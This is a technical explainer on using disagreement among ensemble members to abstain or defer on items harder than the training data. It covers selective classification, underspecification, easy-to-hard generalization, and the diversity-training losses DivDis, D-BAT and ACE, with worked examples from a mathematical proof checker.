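# Ensemble disagreement as a reason to abstain on items harder than the training data

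## Easy labels, hard items and the decision to abstain

Abstention by ensemble disagreement is a safeguard for machine-learning models that work on problems harder than those they were trained on. Developers train several models on the same easy problems, which people can label reliably, and then run all of them on a hard problem. If the models largely agree, the system gives their answer. Otherwise, it gives no answer or passes the problem to a person. The idea combines older research on classifiers that can decline to answer with older research on the many different rules that can fit the same training labels. AI safety researchers are interested in it because models now give answers that people struggle to check.

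### A checker of mathematical solutions

Suppose a team builds a program to decide whether the reasoning in worked solutions to mathematical problems is valid. Each solution is an *item*, meaning one input for the model to answer or classify. In other settings, an item could be a question, an image or a claim. Teachers can label solutions to school problems quickly and with few mistakes, so the team has plenty of those labels. It has almost none for research problems, which are the ones its users want the program to check. The *supervised difficulty* is the range of difficulty over which reliable labels were available for training, and here it ends well below the level of research problems.

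Labels for the hardest items are scarce because experts are slow and make mistakes too. According to *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024), people with doctorates and doctoral students can err as much as 40% of the time on sufficiently specialised physics problems, even though the problems have objective answers. Proofs are also hard to label because there is often no short final answer to compare. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) point out in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* that a computer can mechanically check a proof written in a formal language, but translating research mathematics into such a language can take experts months or years. They also measured how well a language model finds errors in ordinary written proofs, using material from First Proof, a project in which mathematicians referee AI attempts at research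 problems. In a single run, GPT-5.5 found 54% of the errors the referees had identified. A method that splits each proof into self-contained modules and checks them separately found 66%. The test was small (16 proofs, 24 errors), and the researchers kept only proofs on which the referees agreed, so it leaves out the cases that are hardest to judge.

*QED* (2026), which describes a system that writes and checks proofs for open problems, has a more favourable result. Its checker accepted 17 of 214 candidate proofs, and experts in the relevant fields confirmed all 17. However, 17 successes out of 17 are statistically compatible with a true error rate of up to about 16%, and the count does not show how many of the 197 rejected candidates were sound. Experts still had to confirm the accepted proofs, and they may also need to know whether a result is new. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey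 of AI in research mathematics, recounts a screening of 700 supposedly open conjectures in which AI and then human experts found 13 that had an answer, eight of which had already been answered in the literature.

### Why a good score on easy items settles little

Developers usually test a model on held-out items, which come from the same source as the training set but aren't used in training. A checker that judges 98% of held-out school solutions correctly will probably do about as well on the next batch of school solutions. That accuracy may not hold for research solutions, which are a different population. Any difference between the training items and the items a model is used on is a *distribution shift*, and greater difficulty is one kind.

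The checker might learn to accept a solution if its final answer is right, or only if every step is valid. In *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked experts with doctoral-level training to find the earliest wrong step, if any, in 3,400 solutions written by language models. Among solutions with a right final answer, 3.5% contained a wrong step on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems. The share was 18.8% on the competition problems of MATH, and 32.2% and 51.8% on two olympiad-level sets, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. The two rules therefore agree on nearly every solution to the grade-school problems, and a learner would have only a few labels from which to infer the intended rule. On Omni-MATH, the rules disagree on about half of the solutions with right answers. The solutions came from open models of 2024, so the exact percentages may not hold for newer ones.

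The same tests included two trained checkers of similar size, Skywork-PRM-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K. On a 100-point scale that combines accuracy on flawed and on correct solutions, they scored 70.8 and 68.2 on the school problems, but 21.0 and 44.3 on Omni-MATH. Anyone who chose between them by their school results would have picked the much worse checker for olympiad problems. Part of the gap arises because the Qwen model was trained on human labels for the steps of competition problems, so its labels covered harder problems.

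*Underspecification* occurs when several different rules fit the training labels equally well. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) compares it to a system of linear equations with more unknowns than independent equations, where many solutions satisfy every equation. Training still returns a single model, and which one it returns can depend on arbitrary choices such as the random seed, which fixes things like the starting weights.

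McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained the language model BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence implies another, varying only the starting weights of the final classifying layer and the order of the training examples. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on held-out items. But accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2% on sentence pairs that swap subject and object, where a model must recognize that "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". The held-out scores did not indicate which models would do well on these pairs. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) concludes that, without further assumptions, validation on familiar data is not a reliable way to choose a model for unfamiliar data.

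D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a failure in which the training data themselves support the wrong rule. They cite a skin lesion classifier that relied heavily on surgical ink, because doctors had drawn around the lesions they considered cancerous. Any model that makes the best use of such data will use the ink. Comparing the models in an ensemble can expose underspecification, because separately trained models can learn different rules, but it won't reveal a mistake that the data lead all of them to make.

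Models trained only on easy labelled items sometimes do well on harder ones, an ability called *easy-to-hard generalization*. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* includes a case where a model given third-grade problems as examples did almost as well on college problems as one given college examples. By contrast, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) found that training on easy chess puzzles left models no better, or slightly worse, on hard ones. Researchers can make such comparisons only where hard labels exist. For instance, *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) gives models the problems and solutions from MATH levels 1 to 3 but only the questions from levels 4 and 5, and tests how well solvers and evaluators of solutions each generalize. In real use nobody has the hard labels, and Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) warn in *Three Concrete Challenges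 and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* that a method could then be inadequate without anyone noticing until it failed badly.

### Keeping several rules

If many rules fit the labels, developers can keep more than one. In *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) describe easy-to-hard generalization as a case of underspecification. They propose learning a set of classifiers that all fit the training data but give different answers on some new, unlabelled inputs. Developers can then use a few labels from the new domain to pick the intended classifier, as in *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022). Or they can keep the whole set and use its spread of answers to improve *calibration*, the agreement between stated confidence and the observed share of correct answers. Picking one classifier requires trustworthy labels on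 hard items. A team that cannot get them can still use the spread of answers, most simply to decide when to abstain.

Each trained model in such a set is a *hypothesis*, a candidate rule for labelling items. A hypothesis can also be one output head of a model, one of several final layers on top of a shared network. An *ensemble* is a set of hypotheses applied to the same items. *Self-consistency*, by contrast, is the share of repeated samples from one model that give its most common answer. It measures how stable a single hypothesis is, and it can be perfect even when the model follows the wrong rule.

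The table below gives invented verdicts from five checkers on six solutions. V stands for "valid" and F for "flawed".

| Item | Truth | A | B | C | D | E | Majority | Pairs that differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easy) | V | V | V | V | V | V | V, right | 0 of 10 |
| 2 (easy) | F | F | F | F | F | F | F, right | 0 of 10 |
| 3 (hard) | V | V | V | F | V | V | V, right | 4 of 10 |
| 4 (hard) | F | V | F | V | F | V | V, wrong | 6 of 10 |
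| 5 (hard) | V | V | F | V | V | F | V, right | 6 of 10 |
| 6 (hard) | F | V | V | V | V | V | V, wrong | 0 of 10 |

All five checkers answer every easy item correctly. On the four hard items, D gets three right, A and B get two each, and C and E get one each. *Disagreement* is the extent to which ensemble members give different answers to one item, and the last column measures it by counting how many of the ten pairs of checkers differ. Its average over items, the *disagreement rate*, is 0.27.

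Item 6 is the dangerous one because all five checkers wrongly accept it. It could be a research proof that asserts a crucial step without any argument, a kind of gap the checkers never learned to reject from the school labels. This is an extreme case of *joint error*, in which two or more members are wrong on the same item. Joint error also occurs on items 4 and 5. With only two possible verdicts, checkers that are wrong together must give the same wrong verdict. When answers are open-ended, members can be wrong in different ways, and their joint error then shows up as disagreement.

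To *abstain* is to give no answer to an item. To *defer* is to abstain and pass the item to a person or another system. *Coverage* is the share of items that the system answers itself, and *selective risk* is the error rate among those items. *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) adopts the name selective classification for what others had called classification with a reject option, and describes its essence as giving up coverage for accuracy. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) writes a selective classifier as a pair (f, g), where f gives the answer and g(x) is 1 if the system answers item x and 0 if it abstains. Coverage is then the expected value of g(x), and selective risk is the expected value of error times g(x), divided by coverage.

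In the table, a system that always gives the majority verdict has full coverage and errs on two of six items, a risk of 33%. If it abstains whenever two checkers dissent, it drops items 4 and 5, which lowers coverage to 67% (four of six items) and selective risk to 25%. If a referee then judges those two items correctly, one error in six remains. A stricter system that requires unanimity also drops item 3, which it would have got right. Coverage falls to 50%, and selective risk rises back to 33% because one of the three remaining answers, item 6, is wrong. Greater caution can thus leave the remaining answers less reliable, and anyone choosing a threshold has to account for errors that no threshold on disagreement can remove.

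### Two links in the chain

The case for abstaining when models disagree depends on two claims that need separate tests. The first, the *difficulty link*, is that models disagree more on harder items. The second, the *error link*, is that disagreement identifies the items the system would get wrong. Evidence for one is easily mistaken for evidence for the other, because models generally make more mistakes on hard items.

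Both can be measured with *AUROC*, the probability that a score ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, where 0.5 is chance. In the table, with ties counting half, disagreement ranks hard items above easy ones with an AUROC of 0.88, but it ranks the majority's wrong answers above its right ones with an AUROC of only 0.56. Among the hard items alone, the second figure is 0.38, which is below chance. These six items are invented and aren't evidence about real models, but they show how a test that mixes easy and hard items can make disagreement look like a better detector of error than it is on the hard ones.

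A panel of AI judges can work on a related principle, though the judges described here are general language models that were not trained on a common set of easy labels. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports that the evaluation platform MathArena used three such judges to grade AI solutions to the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad. When their marks were close together, the lowest counted. When they were not, each judge received all three evaluations and marked again. People then reviewed every solution. For the solutions of Claude Opus 4.6, the score after human review was 47.0%. The panel gave 46.4%, while two of the judges individually gave 66.1% and 58.9%. The third judge, GPT-5.4, matched the human figure exactly, so the panel was more accurate than the two judges that marked too high but no better than the best judge. On two geometry problems full of long calculations, the reviewers assumed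 that the judges had between them found every relevant issue, so they would not have caught an error that all three missed.

If two hypotheses give different answers to an item that has one right answer, at least one of them must be wrong, but if they agree, both may still be wrong. Disagreement can help a reviewer find errors, as the 100 models of McCoy and colleagues illustrate. Of 9,815 held-out items, all the models were right on 6,526 and all were wrong on 526, some of which arguably had wrong labels in the dataset. On the other 2,763 items, or 28%, some models were right and others wrong. A typical model had an accuracy of about 84%, which implies an error rate of roughly 38% on these disputed items and 7.5% on the rest. A reviewer who read only the disputed items would have seen two-thirds of that model's errors. However, the held-out items resembled the training data, and the other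 third of the errors were on items that every model got wrong, where the models could disagree only by choosing different wrong labels.

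## How disagreement changes as items get harder

Before testing whether models disagree more on harder items, researchers have to decide whether "harder" means harder for human labellers or for the models. Disagreement depends on what the models can do, so an ensemble won't disagree on an exam question that most students get wrong if every model in it can solve the question.

### Hard for people and hard for models

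Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, estimated how hard questions are for language models without using human opinions. They collected published results on six sets of questions in science, mathematics and reasoning, with between 4,354 and 5,870 models per set. To these they applied item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of the test takers and the difficulty of the questions together. Their version, the *Rasch model*, gives model j an ability θ_j and item i a difficulty β_i. The probability of a correct answer is then

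P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_j − β_i))

The model's chance of being right depends only on the difference between its ability and the item's difficulty. The chance is 50% if the two are equal, 88% if ability is two units higher, and 12% if it is two units lower.

The same questions can produce very different amounts of disagreement in different models. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), several models answered 77 questions from the American law school admission test five times each. GPT-5 scored 97% and gave the same answer all five times on 97% of the questions. A small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored 52% and gave the same answer all five times on only 22%. These figures measure disagreement between repeated samples from a single model, not between members of an ensemble.

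Human measures of difficulty are a poor guide to difficulty for models. Kordi and colleagues compared their estimates of model difficulty with school grade, expert ratings, question length and similar measures, using a rank correlation (1 means the same order, 0 no relation). Most correlations were weak and some were negative. The number of reasoning steps correlated with model difficulty at 0.49 on the grade-school problems of GSM8K, but at −0.08 on the competition problems of MATH. Answer length correlated at 0.56 on MATH and −0.28 on MMLU-Pro, a set of questions from many academic subjects.

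Other researchers found a somewhat closer match between model and human difficulty. Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, defined an item's difficulty as the share of eight language models that got it wrong. This measure correlated with human difficulty at 0.35 on HARP and 0.54 on E2H-AMC, two sets of competition problems. Park, Kim and Kim (2026), in *KCSAT-ML*, used 339 mathematics problems from the Korean university entrance examination, which have official error rates from roughly half a million examinees a year. Those rates explained 27% of the variation in models' average accuracy from problem to problem when the models answered with little or no reasoning, and 18% when they reasoned at length.

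How hard an item is for models also depends on which models are tested. When Bao and colleagues split their eight models into two groups of four, the two groups' difficulty rankings correlated at 0.85 on E2H-AMC but only 0.52 on HARP. A team that sorts its items by school grade will not know where its models start to fail, though it may know roughly where its labels stop being reliable.

### How far easy training carries

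Kordi and colleagues also tested whether training at one level of difficulty helps at others. They sorted each set of questions by difficulty into ten equal bins, fine-tuned a model on one bin and tested it on the other nine. They repeated this for every bin and for seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Training helped less the further the test bin was from the training bin, and at large gaps accuracy could fall below that of the original model. But on the school science questions of ARC, training made almost no difference at any level, and on GSM8K the Qwen models generalized moderately well while the Llama models mostly did not.

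Earlier results were more encouraging. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* measures how much of the benefit of hard training data a model can get from easy data:

supervision gap recovered = (Easy − Unsupervised) / (Hard − Unsupervised)

All three terms are accuracies on hard items, after training on easy items, on hard items or on none. The recovered share was usually between 70% and 100%. But on college-level science questions, it fell from 74% after training on eighth-grade questions to 57% after training on third-grade ones, so a wider difficulty gap did some harm here too. In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, a 34-billion-parameter model scored 32.2% on a test covering all five levels of MATH when fine-tuned on levels 1 to 3, compared with 35.4% when fine-tuned on all five.

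The studies conflict partly because they measure difficulty differently. Kordi and colleagues point out that questions that people consider hard may include many that models find easy, which makes the jump from easy to hard smaller than it looks. Their ten bins also allow wider gaps in difficulty than a split into two or three groups. The studies judge success by different standards as well. Suppose a model scores 60% on hard items before training, 64% after training on hard items and 63% after training on easy ones. Training on easy items then achieves 75% of the gain from training on hard items, but it raises the score by only three points.

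Training methods probably matter too. The 2024 work on easy training data used either up to ten examples in a prompt or 160 training items, and it attributes its good results to a few easy examples bringing out knowledge the model already has. Kordi and colleagues instead updated all the model's parameters in five passes through the training bin. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) found that training on easy instances also improved results on hard ones with every method it tried except plain supervised fine-tuning, which Kordi and colleagues used. Supervised fine-tuning can't be the whole explanation, because a lighter form of fine-tuning on 160 items did well in the 2024 work.

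Whether hard training examples help also depends on the amount of data. *Data Difficulty and the Generalization–Extrapolation Tradeoff in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that removing the hardest tenth of the training examples helped when the training set was small and hurt when it was large. Stronger base models also benefited from a wider range of difficulties. Hard examples can hurt small models. In *Limits of Difficulty Scaling* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning on levels 1 to 3 of MATH solved 29.0% of level 4 problems, compared with 24.9% when trained on all levels.

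Training on easy data therefore sometimes carries over to harder items, but not always. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* also acknowledges that its results may not extend to questions, such as unsolved scientific ones, for which almost no amount of human effort would produce reliable labels.

### From accuracy to disagreement

How much an ensemble disagrees on a hard item depends on why the item is hard. Some items are too hard for the labellers but not for the models. On 78 of the 339 Korean problems, more than three-quarters of examinees answered wrongly, yet Gemini 3 Pro at its highest reasoning setting solved 99.4% of the full set, missing about two. An ensemble of such models would rarely disagree, and its agreement would be justified. Other items are too hard for the models, which may guess or follow a misleading cue. Still others have no definite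 answer. For example, many photographs in ImageNet, a large set of labelled images, show several objects although only one label counts as correct, so even very capable models can disagree about them.

Suppose each member of an ensemble answers a true-false item correctly with probability p, independently of the others. Two members disagree when exactly one of them is right. Either member can be the right one, with probability p(1 − p) in each case, so their expected disagreement is 2p(1 − p).

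Under the Rasch model, members whose ability exceeds the item's difficulty by 2 answer correctly with probability p = 0.88, and their disagreement is 0.21. When ability equals difficulty, p is 0.50 and disagreement reaches its maximum of 0.50. When ability is 2 below difficulty, p is 0.12 and disagreement falls back to 0.21. Disagreement is the same for p and 1 − p, so it cannot distinguish an easy item, which most members get right, from a very misleading one, which most get wrong.

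An accuracy of 12% on a true-false item is much worse than tossing a coin. Members that don't know the answer would guess, which gives p = 0.50 and maximum disagreement. Allowing for such guessing puts a member's accuracy halfway between the Rasch value and 1. Disagreement at the same three points is then 0.11, 0.38 and 0.49, and it never falls as items get harder. So whether disagreement keeps rising depends on whether hard items leave the models guessing or mislead them. For instance, a correct final answer reached by an invalid step could mislead all of the checkers described earlier.

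The independence assumption also matters. If the members' successes on an item have a correlation of ρ, expected disagreement is 2p(1 − p)(1 − ρ), so members that tend to fail together disagree less at every level of difficulty. Differences in ability increase disagreement. If one member has an 88% chance of being right and another has a 12% chance, and they answer independently, they will disagree 79% of the time.

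With more than two options, wrong answers can also disagree with each other. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?*, give the general rule that the probability of two independent answers matching is the sum of the squared probabilities of the possible answers. If there are C options and wrong answers are spread evenly, each wrong option has probability (1 − p)/(C − 1), which Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) use as a reference point in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*. With four options, disagreement is then 1 − p² − (1 − p)²/3. If all the wrong answers are the same, disagreement is 2p(1 − p), as with two options.

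The table shows both cases and an intermediate one, in which 70% of wrong answers go to one wrong option and 15% to each of the other two.

| Ability minus difficulty | p | Wrong answers scatter | 70% on one option | All on one option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| −2 | 0.12 | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.21 |
| −4 | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.04 |

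If wrong answers are spread across the options, disagreement peaks at 0.75, when p is 0.25, and stays high even on items that almost every member gets wrong, so hard items are still easy to distinguish from easy ones. If wrong answers concentrate on one option, the hardest items in the table produce as little disagreement as the easiest.

Real models seem to fall between these extremes. Khanbayov and Kurban showed vision-language models the same data charted in eight styles. When a model's most common answer was wrong, it typically made up between two-thirds and three-quarters of that model's wrong answers. Different models can also agree on a wrong answer. In *TutorCaseBench* (2026), a multiple-choice test about teaching, all 11 models picked the same wrong option on 40% of the questions they all missed.

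An ensemble's average accuracy at a given level of difficulty does not determine how much its members will disagree. Suppose the members are right half the time on a group of hard true-false items. If the probability p that a member is right is 0.50 on every item, the disagreement rate is 0.50. If p is 0.88 on half of the items and 0.12 on the rest, average accuracy is the same but the disagreement rate is only 0.21.

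### Disagreement measured by difficulty

Image classification is a clear example of uneven difficulty. Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2021), in *Trivial or impossible*, tested 11 very different networks on ImageNet. At least ten of the 11 were right on 46.0% of the images, and at least ten were wrong on 11.5%. Nearly all the differences in correctness therefore came from the remaining 42.5%, as the formula for two options would suggest. However, ImageNet has 1,000 categories, so networks that are all wrong about an image may still give it different labels, and counts of right and wrong answers don't measure how often this happened.

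*Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty* (2021) measures difficulty by how many layers a network needs before its prediction settles. Images that needed more layers in one network tended to produce less agreement in a separate ensemble. This supports the link between difficulty and disagreement for image classifiers, and the measure of difficulty does not depend on the ensemble.

Bao and colleagues measured how often a single language model changed its answer when they reworded a problem in seven ways, and compared this with the share of other models that got the problem wrong. The correlation was 0.56 on E2H-AMC and 0.53 on HARP. It remained positive, at 0.55 and 0.42, among problems that the model had answered correctly in their original wording, so the instability didn't only reflect the model's own mistakes. But part of it may have nothing to do with mathematics, because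 the measure treats a response without a readable answer as a disagreement. On one problem about complex numbers, the small model Qwen3-8B gave the right answer to two rewordings, the same wrong answer to three and no readable answer to the other two. The measure counts 17 of the 21 pairs of responses, or 81%, as disagreements. Among the five readable answers, 60% of pairs disagree.

*Stable but Hidden* (2026), a study of materials, comes closer to the proposed safeguard because its ensemble consists of different models that all fit the same training data. Disagreement between these models had a correlation of about 0.63 with difficulty across 60 pairs of materials from four systems. The correlation was above 0.60 in three of the systems but −0.18 in the fourth, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero with only 15 pairs. The paper calls the overall result only apparently strong.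 A team that had tested just one of the first three systems could have concluded that disagreement was a reliable measure of difficulty.

Very high correlations can also be partly circular. Park and colleagues found that the spread of right and wrong answers across models explained 77% to 79% of the variation in average accuracy on the Korean problems. They warn that this spread is a function of accuracy, p, because it equals p(1 − p). When they took the spread from runs with reasoning and the accuracy from runs without it, or the reverse, the share explained fell to between 47% and 60%. The direction of the relation can also change, because p(1 − p) peaks when accuracy is one half. Without extended reasoning, most of the models solved fewer than one problem in ten, so the problems they disagree on most should be the easier ones. Once reasoning raises accuracy well above one half, the most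 disputed problems should be the harder ones.

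## Training hypotheses that fit the easy labels and differ on hard items

An ensemble can expose a wrong rule only if at least one member has learned a different one. Developers can train the same network several times and rely on chance to produce different rules, but every run may learn the same rule. They can instead change the training loss (the quantity that training reduces) so that it rewards different answers on hard items. This will produce some disagreement, but the amount may depend more on the loss than on the items.

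### Different starts, same rule

The simplest method is the *deep ensemble*. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) recommend training about five networks separately, each with different random starting weights and a different random ordering of the training data, and averaging their predicted probabilities. Each network is trained only to fit the labels, so any disagreement on new items is a by-product. They also tried training each network on a different random sample of the data, drawn with replacement. This made the results worse, and they note that such a sample contains only about 63% of the distinct training items.

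Ensembles of language models usually have fewer sources of randomness, because their members start from the same pretrained model. Only the initial weights of the new output layer and the order of the training data then vary. *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020) separates these two sources and finds that they contribute about equally to the variation in validation scores. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) also tests a third source, fine-tuning each member on a different random portion of the data.

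None of this changes which rules are easy for a network to learn. Neural networks have a *simplicity bias*, which means they tend to rely on the simplest feature that predicts the labels, even when more complex features predict them as well or better. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) describes an artificial dataset with one simple but imperfect feature and several complex features that predict the label better. Every network relied on the simple feature and misclassified the same items, so combining the networks didn't help. On another dataset with several equally simple features, the networks collectively used all of them, and the ensemble was more accurate than its members. Chance therefore seems to produce useful variety mainly when competing rules are about equally easy to learn. That may be why the 100 BERT models described earlier differed so much on sentences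 with subject and object swapped, even though they shared a pretrained base.

The problem also appears with photographs. Waterbirds is a set of images made by pasting birds onto backgrounds of land or water. In a version called Waterbirds-CC, every waterbird in the training set is on water and every landbird is on land, so a network can fit the labels perfectly using only the background. *Diversify and Disambiguate* reports accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. A plain ensemble of two networks scored 34.8%, below the 50% expected from guessing. Using a few target labels to pick the better network raised this only to 36.0%, because neither network had learned to recognize the birds. Training two heads with the paper's loss and then selecting one in the same way gave 82.4%.

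A shared pretrained base can make ensemble members differ even less. In *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection*, Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues (2024) trained five image classifiers that differed only in their random seeds. All five used the same frozen base, and training changed only the last two layers. The average number of distinct labels per image, which could range from 1 (all members agree) to 5 (all differ), was 1.05 on ordinary ImageNet images and 1.19 on heavily corrupted ones, so disagreement rose only slightly with difficulty. With an average of 1.19, the members can have disagreed on at most 19% of the corrupted images. Ensembles of this kind labelled only 38.6% of those images correctly, so all five members must have given the same wrong label on roughly two-fifths or more of them. Varying the training settings as well as the seeds raised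 the average to only 1.32.

Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, propose the more active remedy of training each new model on features that the earlier models did not use. Their ensembles were much more robust to random noise in the inputs. The methods below act on the models' answers instead of their features, and they need *target items*, which are unlabelled examples of the harder kind. The team building the proof checker could easily collect research solutions for this purpose, since it doesn't need to know which are valid.

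### Three ways to reward disagreement

All three methods reduce a loss with two main parts. One part measures how well each hypothesis fits the labelled easy items, and the other depends on how the hypotheses' answers to the target items are related.

**DivDis**, the method of *Diversify and Disambiguate*, trains several heads on one shared network. Its loss is

Σ fit(head i) + λ₁ Σ MI(head i, head j) + λ₂ Σ balance(head i)

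The first term is the ordinary classification loss of each head on the easy items. The second is the *mutual information* between each pair of heads on the target items:

MI = Σ p(a, b) log [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))]

Here p(a, b) is the share of target items to which one head gives answer a and the other gives answer b, while p(a) and p(b) are the shares for each head alone. Mutual information is zero when the answers are independent, meaning that knowing one head's answer doesn't help predict the other's. Suppose each head accepts half of the target solutions. If they always agree, mutual information is log 2, or 0.69. If they agree on half of the solutions, it can fall to zero. If they never agree, it is 0.69 again, because each head's answer determines the other's. The paper defends this property with the example of a classifier and its opposite, which disagree on everything but rely on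 the same features.

The third term compares each head's average answers on the target items with a chosen distribution, such as the share of each label in the training set. Without it, a head could accept every target solution, and the second term would not penalize this because a constant answer is independent of everything. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much the two added terms count.

**D-BAT**, short for "diversity-by-disagreement training", pushes for disagreement on every target item. Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, train a first model in the usual way and then a second one with the loss

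fit(model 2) + α × average of −log [p₁(V) p₂(F) + p₁(F) p₂(V)]

where p₁(V) is the probability that the first model gives to "valid", and so on. The expression in square brackets is the probability that the two models would differ if each drew its verdict at random from its own probabilities. If both give "valid" a probability of 0.9, that chance is 0.18 and the penalty is 1.71. If the second model lowers its figure to 0.1, the chance rises to 0.82 and the penalty falls to 0.20. The reasoning behind this is pessimistic: nobody knows which of the rules that fit the labels is right on the target items, so the second model should be the one that differs most from the first.

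The two models are separate networks. Pagliardini and colleagues point out that if a fixed pretrained encoder has discarded a feature, no classifier that uses the encoder's output can recover it. Their method, D-BAT, did much better than ordinary training on coloured digits. Each digit always had the same colour in training, and the colours were random in the test. Ordinary training scored 12.3%, and the better of the two D-BAT models scored 90.2%. On Office-Home, a set of pictures of everyday objects in several styles, the score rose from 50.4% to 51.1%, which is within the variation between runs.

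The weight α ranged from one millionth to 1 across their experiments. They warn that if the first model is already right about the target items, weighting disagreement too heavily can cause the second to make errors. For a set of tumour images, they chose α by accuracy on labelled images from a hospital outside the training set. A team with labels only for easy items couldn't tune α that way.

**ACE**, the method of Daniels and colleagues, rewards disagreement only on the target items where the heads are already most likely to differ. For two heads, there are two ways to disagree: V then F, or F then V. ACE calculates the probability of each for every target item, selects the k items with the highest probability in each direction, and trains the heads towards those opposite verdicts:

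(1/k) Σ over top-k(V, F) [−log p₁(V) − log p₂(F)] + (1/k) Σ over top-k(F, V) [−log p₁(F) − log p₂(V)]

k depends on an assumed lower bound, r̄, on how often the rules differ. For N target items, with disagreements split evenly between the two directions, k is N × r̄ / 2, rounded down. Unselected items add nothing to this part of the loss.

### One ACE update

Suppose two proof-checking heads have learned the school labels, and the team gives them six unlabelled research solutions. The team assumes the competing rules differ on at least a third of such solutions, so k = 6 × ⅓ / 2 = 1. The probabilities are invented.

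| Solution | Head 1: p(V) | Head 2: p(V) | Chance of V, F | Chance of F, V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.40 | **0.48** | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.27 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.11 | **0.46** |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| 6 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.18 |

ACE selects solution 2 for the direction V, F and solution 4 for F, V. The total loss is 1.52, the sum of −log 0.80 − log 0.60 for solution 2 and −log 0.70 − log 0.65 for solution 4.

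Training then adjusts the heads to reduce this loss. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose one gradient step of size 1 acts directly on the log-odds of each verdict. Each log-odds value moves toward its assigned verdict by the gap between the head's probability and that verdict. On solution 2, head 1 rises from 0.80 to 0.83 and head 2 falls from 0.40 to 0.31. On solution 4, head 1 falls from 0.30 to 0.24 and head 2 rises from 0.65 to 0.72. The loss drops to 1.15. The heads now disagree more confidently on both solutions, and their probabilities on the other four haven't changed.

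In a real network, the same weights produce all the verdicts, so the step would also change the verdicts on solutions that resemble 2 or 4. The heads must also keep fitting the school labels. Over many steps, a small initial difference can thus grow into two distinct rules. Daniels and colleagues choose the items again for each batch and raise the bound gradually from zero, so that early, unreliable differences do less harm.

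The other two losses would treat the same six solutions differently. D-BAT's penalty is largest on solution 1, at 1.97, because both heads give "valid" a high probability. It is only 0.58 on solution 2, where the heads already disagree. DivDis sets no target for any single solution. Head 1 gives "valid" an average probability of 0.575 and head 2 gives it 0.54, and independent heads with those averages would disagree 49% of the time. DivDis therefore pushes the heads to disagree on about three of the six solutions, while D-BAT pushes towards all six and ACE, with this bound, towards at least two.

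### The mix rate

The right number of disputes depends on the *mix rate*, the share of target items on which the candidate rules give different answers. In ProcessBench, the two rules described earlier, one checking only the final answer and the other every step, disagree on 51.8% of the Omni-MATH solutions with right answers. If half of all solutions reach the right answer, and every wrong answer comes from at least one wrong step, the rules differ on about 26% of all solutions to these olympiad-level problems. The same calculation gives about 2% for the grade-school problems of GSM8K.

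Daniels and colleagues prove which mix rates suit each loss. They call a loss proper if the true set of rules achieves its lowest possible value. For two heads that accept shares a and b of the target items, the disagreement part of the DivDis loss is proper only at a mix rate of

a(1 − b) + (1 − a)b

This rate equals 0.5 whenever either head accepts half of the items. D-BAT's loss is proper only when the true disagreement rate is 1. ACE's loss is proper as long as the assumed bound for each direction of disagreement does not exceed the true rate. Being proper is a minimum requirement, which ordinary training with no disagreement term also meets, though it does nothing to separate the rules.

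The table applies these conditions to 1,000 target items and heads that accept half of them, assuming that training reduces the disagreement part of the loss as far as possible.

| Method | Disputed items | Needless disputes if the rules differ on 100 items | Needless disputes if they differ on 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE, bound 0.1 | at least 100 | none required | none required |
| ACE, bound 0.5 | at least 500 | at least 400 | none required |
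| DivDis | 500 | at least 400 | none required |
| D-BAT | 1,000 | 900 | 500 |

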